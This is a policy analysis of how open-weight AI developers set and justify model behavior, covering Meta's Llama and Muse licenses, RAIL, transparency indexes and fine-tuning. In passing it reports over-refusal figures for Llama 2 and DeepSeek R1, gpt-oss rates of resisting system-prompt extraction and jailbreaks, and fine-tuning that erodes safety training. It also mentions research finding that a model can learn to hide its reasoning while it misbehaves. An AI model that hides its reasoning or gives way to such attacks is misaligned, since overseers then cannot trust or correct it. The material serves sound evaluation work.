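Klyman's data offer only limited support for this idea. For four of the twelve open developers, including Mistral and DeepSeek, Klyman took the policy from terms of service, which mainly govern products a company runs itself. Mistral's 38 prohibitions came from the terms for its platform and chatbot, where it could suspend accounts. Klyman separately lists Mixtral 8x7B, one of Mistral's open-weight models, as having no AUP. The average for open developers therefore partly reflects rules that did not apply to the weights.

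All 30 developers banned illegal content, and more than 40 of the 127 prohibited categories concern things that may be against the law. Klyman takes this as a sign that developers want to limit their liability. The most common specific bans were on false information and harassment, each in 26 policies, while only 21 policies named harm to children. Klyman suggests that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm.

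That may be true, but the comparison is not very strong evidence for it. A general ban on illegal content already covers child sexual abuse material, whereas most false statements are legal, so prohibiting them requires a separate clause.

Other subjects appeared in only a few policies. Seven developers explicitly banned content about weapons and four banned content about eating disorders; Meta and Mistral banned both. Nine startups prohibited political content such as campaign material, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Developers presumably had reasons for these choices, but those reasons can't be learned by counting clauses.

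Klyman suggests several reasons a developer might have no policy, though a count of policies can't show which ones apply. Some developers intend a model only for research and don't want to deter people from testing its safety. Others want businesses to adopt the model and worry that a cautious legal department would choose one with fewer conditions. Some may have rushed the release and left the documents unfinished.

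### Why Meta banned military uses and then made an exception

To explain its restrictions on Llama, Meta says in its FAQ that the license "balances open access to the models with responsibility and protections" against misuse. Meta also says it wants to enable innovation but believes in releasing AI responsibly. This general reason would support almost any list of prohibitions, so particular rules are more useful to examine. Three have attracted attention: the ban on military uses, the exclusion of the European Union, and the permission to train other models on Llama's output.

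In the Llama policies, Meta bans military uses under a heading about activities that risk death or bodily harm. That heading is the closest the list comes to a reason for the ban. In the FAQ, Meta explains at some length what it means by "critical infrastructure", another item under the same heading, but does not discuss the military ban.

The ban became news in November 2024, when Reuters reported on a paper published that June by six Chinese researchers. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to answer questions on military subjects. They hoped the resulting tool, ChatBIT, would help with intelligence and operational decisions. Reuters described the training set of about 100,000 military dialogue records as relatively small.

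Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorized and contrary to its acceptable use policy. It also argued that a single outdated model mattered little, given how much China was already investing in AI.

Three days after the Reuters report, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that Llama was available to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta extended similar access to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta may have been responding to the report, but it had probably begun the arrangements earlier, since more than a dozen companies were involved.

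Clegg gave reasons, arguing that American open models could strengthen national security and that the United States and its allies would benefit if these models, rather than Chinese ones, became the global standard. He also described practical uses, such as helping aircraft technicians search maintenance documents.

These reasons for the exception are hard to reconcile with the heading above the ban. If Meta prohibits military uses because they can kill people, that reason applies to American military uses too. If Meta is concerned about which armed forces use the model, the policy doesn't reflect that, because the ban applies to all of them. Meta's position could be consistent if it wants to approve each military user itself, which would fit its invitation to government agencies and their partners to ask about prohibited uses. But the Llama 4 policy, published five months after Clegg's announcement,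 still contains the general ban.

Klyman notes that OpenAI had also changed its position in January 2024, when it deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies, reportedly to make partnerships with militaries easier. Meta instead left its published rule in place and announced an exception elsewhere, so someone who read only Meta's policy would not learn which armed forces could use Llama.

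### The EU exclusion and the permission to train on outputs

Meta explained its exclusion of the European Union two months before the exclusion appeared in the Llama 3.2 policy. In July 2024 it told the news site Axios that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models from the EU because the regulatory environment there was unpredictable. Axios reported that the difficulty was less with the EU's new AI Act than with its data protection law, particularly how Meta could train models on data from European users.

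The section of Meta's FAQ on the EU exclusion has four questions about whom it covers and none about why it exists. A company based outside the EU, for example, can have developers in its EU office work with the models, but an affiliate based in the EU may not take part in development.

The exclusion restricts who receives a license from Meta, but Europeans can still receive the model's answers through any product that a foreign company builds. Meta therefore can't be trying to protect them from those answers. The exclusion is consistent with a concern about Meta's own legal position, although it does not establish which law Meta had in mind.

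The third rule permits people to train other models on Llama's output, which Meta prohibited until it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Such bans were common. Klyman found that six of the 30 developers prohibited training on outputs, and that another 16 prohibited using their models to build a competing service, which restricts much of the same activity.

Meta presented the change in its launch announcement as a benefit to developers, who could now use its largest model to generate training data for smaller ones. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter the same day arguing that open models were good for Meta as well. He wrote that Meta, unlike its closed competitors, did not depend on selling access to its models, and that it wanted other companies to build a wide range of tools around Llama.

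Klyman guesses that Meta made the change "perhaps in an effort to gain market share". The guess is plausible and doesn't really conflict with Zuckerberg's account. The naming condition also supports it, since Meta gets publicity from every new model called "Llama", even one that contains none of Llama's weights.

So Meta has given reasons connected with all three rules, but it gave them in a press statement, an executive's post and a launch announcement. Its FAQ covers two of the rules without repeating the explanation for either. The tutoring company would receive the rules with the model but would have to search old news for the reasons. Those reasons concern national security, European regulation and competition among developers, so the parents would learn nothing from them about how a model should answer a distressed teenager.

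### The reasoning behind the Responsible AI Licenses

The designers of the Responsible AI Licenses published their reasoning in much more detail. Danish Contractor and colleagues set out the idea in a 2022 paper on behavioral use licensing. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024), which several of them wrote with McDuff, Korjakow and others, restates the argument and examines how people have used the licenses.

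One argument for ready-made licenses with behavioral use clauses is that they help researchers who have built a model but have no legal department. Standard open-source licenses don't limit what people do with a model, and writing a custom agreement takes money and expertise. Without a ready-made license, these researchers can either release the model without restrictions or keep it private. With one, they can release the model and restrict how it is used.

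McDuff and colleagues then consider why the law isn't enough. AI develops faster than legislation, and a developer may want stricter limits than its government has adopted. The developer also knows things about its own model that a general law can't easily take into account. Their example is a translation system that gets many words wrong, which may not matter much if people use it for fun but could be dangerous for medical or legal documents. The developer knows the error rate and can restrict the system's use accordingly.

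The translation example connects a restriction to a fact about the model. Someone can check the error rate, ask whether it makes medical use dangerous, and propose dropping the restriction when a better version appears. A heading such as "risk of death or bodily harm" can't be tested this way, since it would apply equally to a good model and a bad one.

In 2022, BigScience published an explanation of its license for BLOOM and tied the license to an ethical charter that the project had already written. Among other things, the license prohibits using the model to predict whether a person will commit a crime or fraud. Readers who disagree with the charter can still see which values the restrictions were meant to serve.

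People who adopt such a license don't necessarily share all this reasoning. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four researchers and software developers who had released well-known projects under such licenses. The interviewees said they wanted to share their work but worried about how people might use it. One, who worked on robots, wanted a clause on physical destruction, which other licenses lacked. Another said licensing was "not our expertise" and that changing a license would have taken resources the team didn't have.

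The four interviews suggest that some adopters had a general worry about misuse and relied on someone else to write clauses addressing it. Four interviews are too few to establish why thousands of others chose these licenses.

### How restrictions spread by copying

RAIL licenses spread quickly. McDuff and colleagues report that 209 repositories on Hugging Face had one in September 2022, about 1% of those with any license. By January 2024 the number was 41,700, or 24%, and only Apache 2.0 was more common. Another 3,566 repositories had the Llama 2 license.

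Not all 41,700 reflect a separate decision to restrict use, because Stable Diffusion came with a RAIL license, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the restrictions. Image generators were also the most common type of model with a behavioral use license, so much of the growth was probably due to hobbyists and small firms who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion.

RAIL ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and the Creative Commons licenses. In the newer sample from Chae and colleagues, custom licenses containing an AUP, including RAIL, Llama and DeepSeek's older license, account for 17.8% of models. This doesn't show that RAIL has declined since 2024, because one study covered every licensed repository and the other only the 500 most popular models. Both studies find that permissive licenses lead among the most downloaded models.

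Developers also copy restrictions when no license requires it. For each pair of the 30 policies, Klyman calculated the share of the 127 categories that either both policies prohibited or neither did. The policies of BigScience, Databricks and BigCode (a research project that makes programming models) matched on more than 90%.

This measure makes short policies look more alike than they are. The Technology Innovation Institute's policy had six prohibitions and the American company Together's had seven. Even with none in common, the two policies would match on 114 of the 127 categories, or about 90%, because both omit nearly all of them. For the closest matches, the wording is better evidence of copying than the score.

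Baidu's and DeepSeek's terms of service prohibited content that endangers national security, subverts state power or damages the honor of the state. Klyman traces this language directly to the safety requirements that Chinese authorities issued for generative AI in February 2024. Neither company gave a reason for these clauses, but it is fairly clear that they included them because the authorities required developers to address those risks.

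Copying lets a deployer that uses several models follow one familiar set of rules, and it gives a small developer a text that someone with legal training has probably read. McDuff and colleagues favor more standardization for this reason, with additional clauses allowed in fields such as medicine. They compared 77 clauses from seven licenses and reduced them to 22 distinct restrictions, so the licenses already overlap a good deal. Nearly all seven licenses prohibit discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

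But Klyman points out that a developer that reuses another's policy is less likely to consider each provision carefully. Bode's policy, for example, follows Meta's wording with the name changed. Its developers might prohibit operating heavy machinery with a language model only because Meta did. Any further reason for a copied rule has to come from the developer that first wrote it, and the copy doesn't include that reason.

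### What companies tell users when they enforce a policy

A company can also give reasons later, when it suspends an account or blocks a request. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have studied this in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose.

The first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) assessed whether users receive a justification when a company takes action against them for violating its usage policy. Only two of the ten companies gave any, according to Klyman, and only three disclosed how they enforced their policies. All ten published their lists of permitted and prohibited uses.

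For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), researchers contacted 19 developers, and 14 reported on their own practices. According to Klyman, seven of the 14 disclosed whether they justify enforcement decisions to users, and eight disclosed whether users can appeal. Google disclosed that it had never taken an enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

Some of the rise from two in ten to seven in fourteen may be progress, but the researchers changed the method between the two editions. In 2023 they relied on what companies had already published, while in 2024 companies could supply new information for the index. The 2024 edition also included developers that the first had not scored.

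*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced the questions about justification and appeals with questions about how often companies enforce their policies and whether the rules differ between regions. There is therefore no newer figure to show whether more companies explain their enforcement decisions now than in 2024.

The 2025 edition shows how little some open-weight developers disclose about their policies beyond the list of use restrictions. Meta met two of the five criteria for acceptable use policies, the lowest score among the 13 companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral met three, and Anthropic met all five. Wan and colleagues report that every company disclosed who may use its model and for what. Those two disclosures would account for Meta's whole score, so it would have received no credit for disclosing its enforcement process, enforcement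 statistics or regional differences. The lack of credit for regional differences is odd, because the Llama 4 policy contains an EU exclusion.

Overall scores fell as well. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Meta went from 60 out of 100 in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and Mistral from 55 to 18. Alibaba and DeepSeek, scored for the first time, received 26 and 32. The totals for the two years are not strictly comparable, since only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same and the researchers made several others harder. They also scored Mistral on a closed model, Medium 3, so its score is weak evidence about its open-weight releases.

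The questions about justification also covered only whether a company tells a user why it acted against them, perhaps by naming the rule they broke. A company could do this every time without explaining why it has the rule. Even this kind of explanation is rare for downloaded models, because there is usually no account to suspend. Meta says in its FAQ that it can't see what people type into a downloaded Llama model or what the model outputs, unless they send it to Meta or publish it.

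In one respect, Meta has become less open about how its models behave. Wan and colleagues point out that Meta published neither a technical report for Llama 4 nor a list of risks like the one in its Llama 2 report. A deployer could therefore learn more about what Meta wanted from Llama 2, released in 2023, than from Llama 4, released in 2025.

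## Which behavior does the developer set, and which does the deployer?

A developer sets a model's default behavior before releasing the weights, and a deployer that changes nothing gets all of it. The deployer can later change most of that behavior through instructions, further training, filters or a different host. But a deployer will only change a default it knows about, and developers describe some defaults in detail and others hardly at all.

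### How training creates default behavior

Developers usually train a language model in stages, and they make choices about its behavior in each one. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers choose early on what to leave out of this collection. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, OpenAI filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, with a focus on hazardous knowledge about biology.

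Meta filtered the training data much less for Llama 2. In *Llama 2* (2023), the model's technical report, Meta's researchers explain that they did this because a model that has seen hateful text can more easily learn to detect it, and because a heavy filter might accidentally remove text about some demographic groups. They also observed that models trained on less filtered data needed fewer examples of safe behavior later. They acknowledged that, as a result, anyone deploying the pretrained version would have to add safety measures first.

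Outsiders can't easily tell how filtering the training data affected a model. If the model gives a vague answer about a virus, the filter may have removed the facts before the model could learn them, or later training may have taught it to avoid them.

A pretrained model only continues text. If someone types a question, the model might respond with five more, as though it were writing a quiz. Developers therefore train it to imitate good answers to example requests, a stage called instruction tuning. In the safety part of this training, Meta's annotators wrote prompts that might provoke a bad answer from Llama 2, then wrote the answer it should give.

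The prompts covered the risks that Klyman matched to the Llama 2 AUP, which Meta grouped into crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice. But the annotators also had guidelines on how to answer, which the AUP lacks. Under these guidelines, a good reply should first address any immediate safety concern, then explain the risks of what the person is asking for, and offer further information if possible.

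Under those guidelines, the reply to the message about the rope should have addressed the teenager's safety first. The guidelines would be more useful to the parents than anything in Meta's licenses, but they come from the methods section of a research paper and describe only Llama 2.

In preference training, people compare answers instead of writing them. Meta's annotators wrote a provocative prompt, read several answers from the model and chose the safest according to the guidelines. Meta trained a separate program, called a reward model, to predict their choices, then used reinforcement learning to adjust Llama 2 toward answers that the reward model scored highly. Before this training, the model wrote a scam email asking for $10,000 when a tester requested one. A later version refused and explained why such emails are harmful.

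Meta switched to this method after only a few thousand written examples, because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. After that, annotators influenced Llama 2 mostly by choosing among answers it had written.

Meta also used context distillation. It put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of provocative prompts, collected the answers, and trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. A deployer can read and delete an ordinary instruction, but the effect of this one was trained into the weights. The technique sometimes made good answers vaguer, so Meta kept a new answer only when the reward model scored it higher than the old one.

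The developer also chooses how much safety training to do. Meta trained six versions of the model on the same 900,000 or so examples of helpful behavior, adding between none and all of its roughly 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the model handled risky prompts better and its average helpfulness score stayed the same. But Meta measured both with its own reward models, so a high safety score means the answers matched Meta's guidelines. Someone with different guidelines might score them differently.

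Training Llama 2 on more safety data also led it to refuse more harmless requests. With all the safety data, it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in Meta's helpfulness tests, but it refused a far larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of candy. Meta had to decide how many of these mistakes were acceptable, and everyone who deployed Llama 2 started from that decision.

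### What Meta discloses about its newer models

Meta's model card for Llama 4, reproduced on Microsoft's catalog page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, describes a "great emphasis" on reducing refusals of harmless prompts. Meta also removed "preachy and overly moralizing language" and revised its safety examples to follow tone guidelines, which the card doesn't include.

Meta's documents for Llama 4 include a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that Meta offers as a template for deployers. Under this prompt, the model should recognize when people only want someone to listen. It should never lecture people to be nicer, should avoid phrases such as "it's important to", and should not refuse prompts about political and social issues. It also need not be respectful when a user asks for something rude. This prompt is the nearest thing to a behavior policy in the documents, but it is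 only a suggestion to deployers, so it is weak evidence of what Meta trained the model to do when nobody gives it instructions.

Meta states some general values on the card. It wants its AI to respect free expression and people's autonomy, and it says that even content that seems problematic can sometimes serve a valuable purpose. Microsoft's page lists this passage under "Known limitations", where a deployer would probably not look for the developer's values.

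Meta was more specific about politics when it launched Llama 4 in April 2025 with *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* quotes the company's aim that Llama should "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Meta reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with Llama 3.3 to below 2%, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). The New Zealand site interest.co.nz lists two further results: Llama 4 answered one side of an issue but refused the other less than 1% of the time, and it showed a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3 and about as often as Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI.

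These figures depend on which topics Meta counted as debated and what it counted as a strong lean. A deployer in another country might choose different topics. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, objected to the goal of reducing refusals, telling Axios that refusals are an important part of a usable model and that it was strange to advertise having fewer of them. His objection seems right for dangerous requests but less convincing for political ones, since someone who asks for the arguments for and against rent control can reasonably expect an answer.

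Stanford researchers looked for a fuller account of Llama 4's training when scoring it for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. According to Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, Meta said it used "a range of techniques" to make its models follow policies that are helpful to users and developers. The researchers gave Meta no credit for this because it didn't identify the techniques. Meta also received no credit for disclosing the instructions it gave the people who produced training data, or the purpose of any text it generated with other models. Deployers therefore couldn't read the policies Meta had for Llama 4's behavior.

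Meta has given a clearer reason for the extra safety training of Muse Spark Open. In PyTorch's announcement, a team at Meta wrote that the training makes the model harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". When Meta runs a model itself, it can add other protections around it, but someone who downloads the weights gets only the protection that is in them. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the closed model inside its Meta AI assistant. Meta judged that, without safeguards, this model's abilities in chemistry and biology probably reached its "high risk" category, and it released the model after adding several layers of protection.

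Muse Spark Open and the closed Muse Spark 1.3 share a base model, so the difference in their safety training was Meta's choice, made for a reason that a deployer can understand and check. Meta also reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", but it doesn't name the categories in its announcement and leaves the detailed results to the model card.

Meta trained the smaller Muse Glimmer to recognize sensitive information, share as little of it as possible and keep work on the user's device, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card from Unsloth, a company that distributes modified versions of models. Meta also published the model's violation score on a privacy test called CI Memories, where lower is better. Muse Glimmer scored 26.4, compared with 12.1 for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 53.4 for Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Muse Glimmer evidently doesn't always follow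 Meta's privacy principle, and a deployer handling medical records would learn more from the score than from the principle.

### What DeepSeek and Alibaba disclose

The Chinese developers describe their training methods at some length but say less about the behavior they want. In its January 2025 technical report on R1, DeepSeek describes a final round of reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers. According to the report, R1 did worse than the earlier V3 on a test of short factual questions in Chinese, mainly because the safety training led it to refuse some of them. DeepSeek estimates that R1 would have scored above 70% without that training, but does not identify the questions R1 refused.

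In its May 2025 report on Qwen3, Alibaba's Qwen team describes reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. For open-ended questions, the team wanted helpful, engaging answers in a natural style. Almost any developer would want the same, so that goal doesn't help a deployer predict which requests Qwen3 will refuse.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

OpenAI is unusual in publishing both open weights and a detailed behavior policy. It released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0 with a separate usage policy, and trained both models "to follow OpenAI's safety policies by default". It used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. OpenAI expects their personality to be similar to ChatGPT's because it trained them in similar ways.

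A deployer can therefore read the Model Spec and get a fair idea of what OpenAI was aiming for. Deployers of Llama 4 lack this advantage because Meta kept the guidelines it mentioned private. But the gpt-oss card refers to "safety policies", and the Model Spec also covers other topics, such as how to present contested political questions, so some of its rules may not describe gpt-oss.

OpenAI also avoids promising how products built on gpt-oss will behave. It publishes "system cards" for some of its own products, but it calls the gpt-oss document a model card because other organizations will build the systems and make "their own decisions about how to keep those systems safe". Some of these organizations will need to add safeguards that OpenAI's own services already have.

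Both models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI deliberately did not train them to keep bad content out of this reasoning, because earlier research had found that a model trained this way can learn to hide its thinking while still misbehaving. The reasoning may therefore contain text that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, so OpenAI tells deployers to filter or summarize it before showing it to users. A tutoring company that displayed the unfiltered reasoning to help students follow the steps could expose them to such text.

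The card also includes scores for self-harm, the parents' concern. In a test with long, realistic conversations, the larger model avoided unsafe answers in 95% of those about a person's intent to self-harm and 91% of those about instructions for self-harm. OpenAI's closed o4-mini scored 86% and 90%. Another language model graded the answers. OpenAI made the test difficult on purpose, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower. A deployer can still use the scores to compare the policy with the behavior of the unmodified model.

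### Defaults inherited from other models

Some defaults come from a developer that the deployer has never heard of. A company can train its model on another model's answers (distillation) or on another model's judgments of which answers are better. In both cases, the trained model may pick up behaviors from the other model without containing any of its weights.

Chae and colleagues call this the "hidden heritage" problem. Developers rarely disclose these influences in a standard way, so a deployer can't tell, for example, whether a model's way of refusing came from its own developer or from an earlier model. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would list the models and synthetic data behind a release and explain where its safety behavior came from.

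A distilled model's behavior can come from more than one developer. DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1, so the resulting models started with Alibaba's or Meta's weights and learned behaviors from DeepSeek's model. Chae and colleagues report that two sets of terms apply to them, the MIT license and the original model's terms. DeepSeek included both source models in the new models' names, and Meta discloses that it distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark. Deployers can use this information to decide which models to examine, but they can't learn from it which behaviors the new model inherited.

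The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, pointed out in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that a political refusal in an underlying model can affect every product that uses it. The Board warned that applications built on many major models may unintentionally spread restrictions that reflect governments' efforts to suppress criticism. Users may not notice, since some of the refusals the Board recorded were very short and gave no explanation.

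A fine-tuner that knows about a default like this can change it. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China, and announced what it had changed and why. A company that built a customer service tool on the original R1 might never have asked it a political question, and would have passed on the refusals without knowing.

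### What hosts and deployers can change

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* describes what each company involved can do once a model is public. The nonprofit Partnership on AI drew it up after a workshop with GitHub in April 2024. The paper divides the companies into model providers, model adapters, hosting services and application developers, and assigns 15 safety measures among them. These groups correspond closely to the developers, fine-tuners, hosts and deployers in this report.

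Some of the assignments are straightforward, such as filtering training data, which is mainly the developer's responsibility and secondarily the fine-tuner's. The developer and the deployer both help disclose that content is AI-generated, with the deployer adding visible notices. The map records what workshop participants thought companies should do, so it isn't evidence that companies do it. Partnership on AI also cautions that the chain isn't really linear. For instance, a host that runs a model may be able to monitor its use much as a deployer can.

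The system prompt is usually the easiest thing to change. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to rank instructions by source. A "system" message, which a host can write, outranks a "developer" message from the customer building the application, and both outrank the user's messages. OpenAI intends this ranking to let hosts and deployers each control guardrails at their own level. A company that runs the weights on its own machines can write both kinds of message.

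The models do not always keep to this ranking. In tests where users tried to get the model to reveal its system message, gpt-oss-120b resisted 83% of the time and o4-mini 99%. When users tried to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions, gpt-oss-120b resisted 78% of the time, the smaller gpt-oss model 64%, and o4-mini 92%. OpenAI concludes that a deployer may have less success stopping jailbreaks through the system message in gpt-oss than OpenAI has in o4-mini. A deployer can set a rule in the system message, but it shouldn't rely on that alone for anything important.

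Filters work separately from the model. Meta's classifier Llama Guard, for example, can screen users' messages and the model's answers. The 14 categories in Llama Guard 4 include suicide and self-harm, elections, and specialized advice. A deployer decides whether to use the filter and what happens when it flags something, so two products with the same weights can refuse different requests.

For common uses such as chatbots, Meta evaluated Llama 4 in systems that included an earlier version of its safety filter, Llama Guard. A company that uses the downloaded weights without the filter is running a different system from the one Meta tested. Microsoft's copy of the model card includes Meta's advice that developers deploy these protections and do their own safety testing, but a busy contractor could easily read the good results and miss the advice.

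The choice of host can matter too, because a host can add its own instructions or filters, and sometimes its own terms, as in NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer*. Muse Spark Open was available from seven hosting platforms on the day of its release, including Groq and Together AI.

A host may also run a compressed copy to save memory. Meta found that its compressed versions of Muse Glimmer scored between 0.2% and 1.0% lower on average across 15 common benchmarks. Those benchmarks measured accuracy and did not test whether the compressed versions refuse the same requests or use the same tone as the original.

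### What fine-tuning does to the defaults

People who have a model's weights can deliberately remove its safety training. Fine-tuning the model can also weaken that training by accident, which is more relevant to an ordinary business.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) is an early study of these accidents. The researchers built a test of harmful requests in 11 categories, based on the uses prohibited by Meta's policy for Llama 2 and OpenAI's usage policy. They were therefore judging models by rules written for people, much as Meta had done in training Llama 2. They then fine-tuned models on various data, some of it harmless, and ran the test again.

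Before fine-tuning, the smallest Llama 2 chat model gave clearly harmful answers to 0.3% of the requests. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, it did so for about 16%. Most of the safety training survived, but fine-tuning had unintentionally made the model far less reliable.

The study is three years old, and newer models may do better or worse. It also tested only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether a model will keep its political balance, its tone or its willingness to admit that it is an AI after fine-tuning. Every example in a fine-tuner's data has a tone, which the model will probably learn whether or not anyone intended it to. Political questions may not appear in the data, in which case any change in how the model answers them would be a side effect that nobody was looking for.

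OpenAI fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to test whether a skilled, well-funded attacker could make it dangerous in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. Its researchers concluded that neither of the altered versions, which they did not release, reached the company's threshold for "High" capability. Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, of which OpenAI acted on 11.

This is useful evidence about a severe kind of misuse, but it has little bearing on the tutoring app. OpenAI's self-harm scores describe the model as released. A firm that trains gpt-oss on chemistry lessons can't assume that the 95% still applies, and the card has no figure for the model after such training, so the firm would have to run its own test. Fine-tuning can also help, and OpenAI suggests using it to make the models more resistant to the jailbreaks a deployer encounters.

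### Whether fine-tuners and deployers publish their own rules

Some organizations that deploy models write rules for them. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists the risks that a government agency applying Singapore law uses to test AI applications. Hateful text, for example, includes insults based on race, religion and other identities that the law protects. The mildest level of hateful text covers negative stereotypes, such as a statement that women should marry rich and stay at home.

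Another category covers misconduct, divided into illegal acts and legal acts that society condemns. The agency therefore explicitly goes beyond the law. Because the list defines which answers count as unsafe, it resembles a behavior policy more than an AUP does. A developer in another country could hardly have written it, since it depends on local law and local views of what is acceptable. The list still doesn't specify what the application should say instead of an unsafe answer.

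It is unclear how many deployers publish anything similar. Fine-tuners seem more likely to pass on someone else's document, as Bode's developers did when they reused Meta's acceptable use policy. The policy lists what users may not do with Bode but does not explain how fine-tuning changed its answers.

Many deployers write behavior rules in the system prompt, such as which subjects the model should avoid, what name it should use and how long its answers should be. But they often keep the prompt secret, and OpenAI treats it as a failure when a user gets gpt-oss to reveal one. The parents might learn more about the tutoring app from its system prompt than from any published policy, if the company agreed to show it.

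### A city's benefits chatbot

Suppose an American city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about rent support and food assistance. It hires a contractor, which fine-tunes Llama 4 on several thousand old replies from caseworkers. The contractor writes a system prompt based on Meta's template, adds Llama Guard and rents space from a cloud host. Residents see a chat window with the city's logo.

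One resident asks whether she has to report the cash she earns from babysitting, and the chatbot refuses to answer. Meta trained Llama 4 to refuse fewer harmless questions, but the contractor's fine-tuning may have changed that, particularly if the caseworkers' replies it used often told people to call the office about such matters. Llama Guard may instead have blocked a good answer as specialized advice. Meta's model card describes the company's general aim, while the contractor has the filter settings and the caseworkers' replies. The resident can't tell what caused the refusal, and the city may not know either.

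Someone else asks whether the mayor was right to cut rent support. Llama 4 discusses both sides by default, and if the contractor kept Meta's template, the prompt also includes an instruction not to refuse political questions. That may suit a general assistant, but a city might well want its chatbot to explain the new rules and decline to judge the mayor. The city could ask the contractor to add one sentence saying so to the system prompt. Meta stated its original aim in its launch announcement, but the city's decision would be recorded only in that prompt.

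A third resident asks, "Am I talking to a real person?" Meta's template has the model introduce itself as Llama 4, but the contractor replaced that line with "You are the city's benefits assistant." The caseworkers had signed their old replies with their own names, so the fine-tuned model might answer that it is Denise from the housing office, which nobody would have chosen. Meta's acceptable use policy forbids licensees to present the model's output as human, but it doesn't tell the model how to reply. The contractor could have removed the signatures before training or told the model to say that it is an AI. The city could have put a notice above the chat window.

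The tone also has several sources. Meta trained Llama 4 to sound natural and not to moralize, following unpublished guidelines. The caseworkers' replies were formal and full of references to regulations, and the model probably learned to write like them. In its contract, the city had asked for plain, friendly language. If the contractor put that request in the system prompt, it conflicts with the thousands of formal replies the model was trained on, and residents may get a friendly greeting followed by a paragraph of legal terms.

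The table lists who set each behavior in this example and where that is documented. It doesn't show who should justify each behavior.

| Behavior | Who set it | Who could have changed it | Which document records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Meta, then the contractor through fine-tuning and the filter | The contractor, the host, or the city through its contract | Meta's model card for the general aim; the contractor's filter settings for the rest |
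| Political neutrality | Meta; the contractor by keeping the template | The contractor or the city, with a line in the system prompt | Meta's launch announcement and model card; the unpublished system prompt |
| Saying it is an AI | The contractor, by accident, through the signed replies | The contractor, by editing the data or the prompt; the city, with a notice | Meta's AUP forbids a false claim; no document gives the model's answer |
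| Tone | Meta, then the caseworkers whose replies the contractor used | The contractor, through the data and the prompt | Meta's unpublished guidelines; the city's contract |

The contractor will probably replace Llama 4 at some point, because newer models are better and often cheaper. It can copy the system prompt to the new model and repeat the fine-tuning, but any default behavior that nobody wrote down may change. A resident who asks about the mayor again could then get a different kind of answer, even though nobody at the city decided on the change.

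## Can a developer enforce its terms after release?

A developer that releases a model's weights has few ways to enforce its terms afterward. It usually can't see what people do with their copies. Even when it discovers a violation, it may have a weak case in an American court, and developers have rarely brought one.

Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley examine the American law in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). They ask whether developers own anything they can license and, if not, whether they could enforce their terms through a contract instead.

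### Whether anyone owns the weights

A license gives permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. Suppose a company owns the copyright in a program and lets people copy it on condition that they keep the company's name on it. Someone who removes the name has no permission to copy it, so the company can sue for copyright infringement. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2008 appeals court decision, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, which treated the terms of an open-source license as enforceable conditions of this kind. Copyright applies to everyone, so the company can sue strangers as well as its customers.

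Courts distinguish conditions on the permission to copy from other promises in a license, which the owner can enforce only under contract law. A ban on using a model to write fake reviews has little to do with copying, so a court might treat it as a promise of this kind even if copyright protected the weights.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights. American copyright requires a human author. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but a program sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office takes a similar view of prompts, comparing them to instructions for a commissioned artist, which don't make the person who gives them the author of the work. Copyright also doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

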